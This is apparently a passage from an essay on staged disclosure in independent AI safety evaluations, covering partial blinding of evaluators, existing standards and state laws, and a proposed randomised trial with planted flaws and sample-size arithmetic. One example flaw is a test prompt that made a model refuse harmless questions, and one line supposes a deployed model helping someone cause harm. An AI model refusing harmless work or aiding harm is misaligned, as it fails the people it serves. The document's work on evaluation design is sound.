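An easier arrangement is to blind only part of the team. One member reads everything on the first day and steps in if the others are about to waste time or have misunderstood how the model works. Her corrections could reveal the developer's conclusion, for example if she questions only tests that make the model look dangerous. She should log each intervention so that readers can look for a pattern.

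Safety has to override the procedure. If the team finds in step 3 that a model already in use is helping someone cause harm, the team should tell the developer at once and record that it broke the seal.

Developers would also have to agree to this. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can refuse to stage its disclosures, or ruin the sequence by sending its whole system card on the first day. Its one fair objection is that the team's first judgement may contain mistakes the developer could have corrected in an hour. In the example, a newspaper might quote the 12 and ignore the 9. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the auditors' conclusions. Publishing both judgements together, after corrections, would address most of this concern, although it can't prevent selective quotation.

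A blind evaluator may fail more safe models, but her agreement with the developer is more convincing. A developer that is confident in its model and needs to convince sceptical customers might therefore accept the risk. Developers with doubts about their models have more reason to refuse, and their models most need a blind evaluation. A voluntary scheme would tend to miss those models unless regulators or large customers insisted on blinding.

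### Do existing standards control the order?

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent third-party evaluation by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for a credible assessment. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need sufficient access to the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. They must also be open about their methods. None of these conditions concerns what evaluators should read first. Evaluators could choose staged disclosure, but they could also meet the conditions after reading the developer's conclusions on the first day.

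The proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues sets out eight design principles, none of which covers the order in which auditors receive information. Several would help an auditor resist a developer's framing. For example, auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's approach. The proposal also describes four levels of assurance, from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on information from the company to higher ones where they take less for granted. A rule on order would fit into this scheme, because auditors aiming for a higher level could be required to record their own judgement before reading the company's.

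Charnock and colleagues quote provisions of SB 315, the Illinois law on yearly audits, but those provisions don't set the order in which the auditor receives information. An auditor has to read a company's published safety framework to check whether the company has followed it. But she could examine the records and decide whether the company complied before reading the company's own account of its compliance.

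California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations if they demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as Kalkar and colleagues quote it. The state could ask applicants to document how they keep a developer's conclusions from influencing their own. This would affect only organisations that seek designation, and the law doesn't require developers to use designated ones.

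### A randomised test with planted flaws

An experiment could test whether staged disclosure helps evaluators find more mistakes. Researchers could prepare realistic dossiers on fictional AI models, each containing a system description, test results, transcripts and the developer's conclusion that the model is safe. In each dossier they would plant one flaw serious enough to undermine that conclusion. For example, the developer might have overlooked a group of potential attackers, used a prompt that made the model refuse harmless questions, or counted a missing survey answer as a "no", as Anthropic did.

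The researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One would read the developer's conclusion first, and the other would read it only after recording a provisional judgement. Both groups would eventually receive the same documents and have the same total time, so if delaying the conclusion wasted reviewers' time, their results would reflect that. Reviewers who read the conclusion first should also write a provisional judgement at the halfway point. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might come from writing a judgement rather than from the order of reading.

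The main result would be the share of final reports that identified the planted flaw. An assistant would remove any mention of the order from the reports, and people who didn't know which group each reviewer belonged to would then score them. The provisional judgements would also show how often reviewers found the flaw and then dropped it after reading the developer's conclusion.

Suppose 70% of the reviewers who see the conclusion last find the flaw, and only 50% of those who see it first. The usual formula for the number of reviews needed in each group is

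n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (its significance level). Here n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90 reviews per group and 180 in all. Smaller effects need much larger trials. To detect a fall from 70% to 60%, the researchers would need about 350 reviews per group.

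At four person-months each, 180 reviews would take 60 person-years, so the researchers would have to use much shorter ones. Two-day reviews would take 360 working days in total, which a funder could afford. But they would be less realistic, because two days give a reviewer little chance to gather the strong evidence of her own that might keep her from anchoring on the developer's estimate.

Finding 180 qualified reviewers would be hard, so some people would have to do several reviews. Reviews by the same person tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If each reviewer did three reviews in the same group, and her results had a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many reviews. That is about 126 reviews per group, or 84 reviewers in total. The study would need fewer people if everyone worked in both orders, because differences between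 reviewers would largely cancel out. But a reviewer who had formed her own view first in one review might keep doing so in the next, even if that dossier opened with the developer's conclusion.

The trial also needs dossiers without a planted flaw, since a group could find more flaws just by objecting to everything. Adding 45 reviews of sound dossiers to each group would bring the total from 180 to 270, before adjusting for repeat reviewers. Reviewers would know that some dossiers contained flaws but not how many. Even knowing this might make them more suspicious than evaluators usually are, and so shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers could avoid the problem by slipping mock cases into an evaluator's ordinary work, as the Houston laboratory does. They shouldn't plant errors in the files of a real model, because reviewers might miss one, and it could then influence a decision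 to release the model.

The choice of flaws could decide the trial's result. If most were gaps in the threat model, evaluators would probably benefit from recording their own threat model first. Reading the developer's reasoning from the start might help more if most of the flaws could be found only through that reasoning. Both sides should therefore agree on the mixture of flaws before the trial begins, preferably based on mistakes that reviewers have found in real safety cases.

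The same trial could measure w, the weight reviewers put on the developer's figure. The researchers would set that figure at 2 points in a randomly chosen half of the dossiers and 6 in the other half, and leave the evidence unchanged. Dividing the difference between the reviewers' average final estimates for the two halves by 4 would give w. Calculating w separately for each of the trial's groups would show whether, and by how much, reading the conclusion last reduces it.
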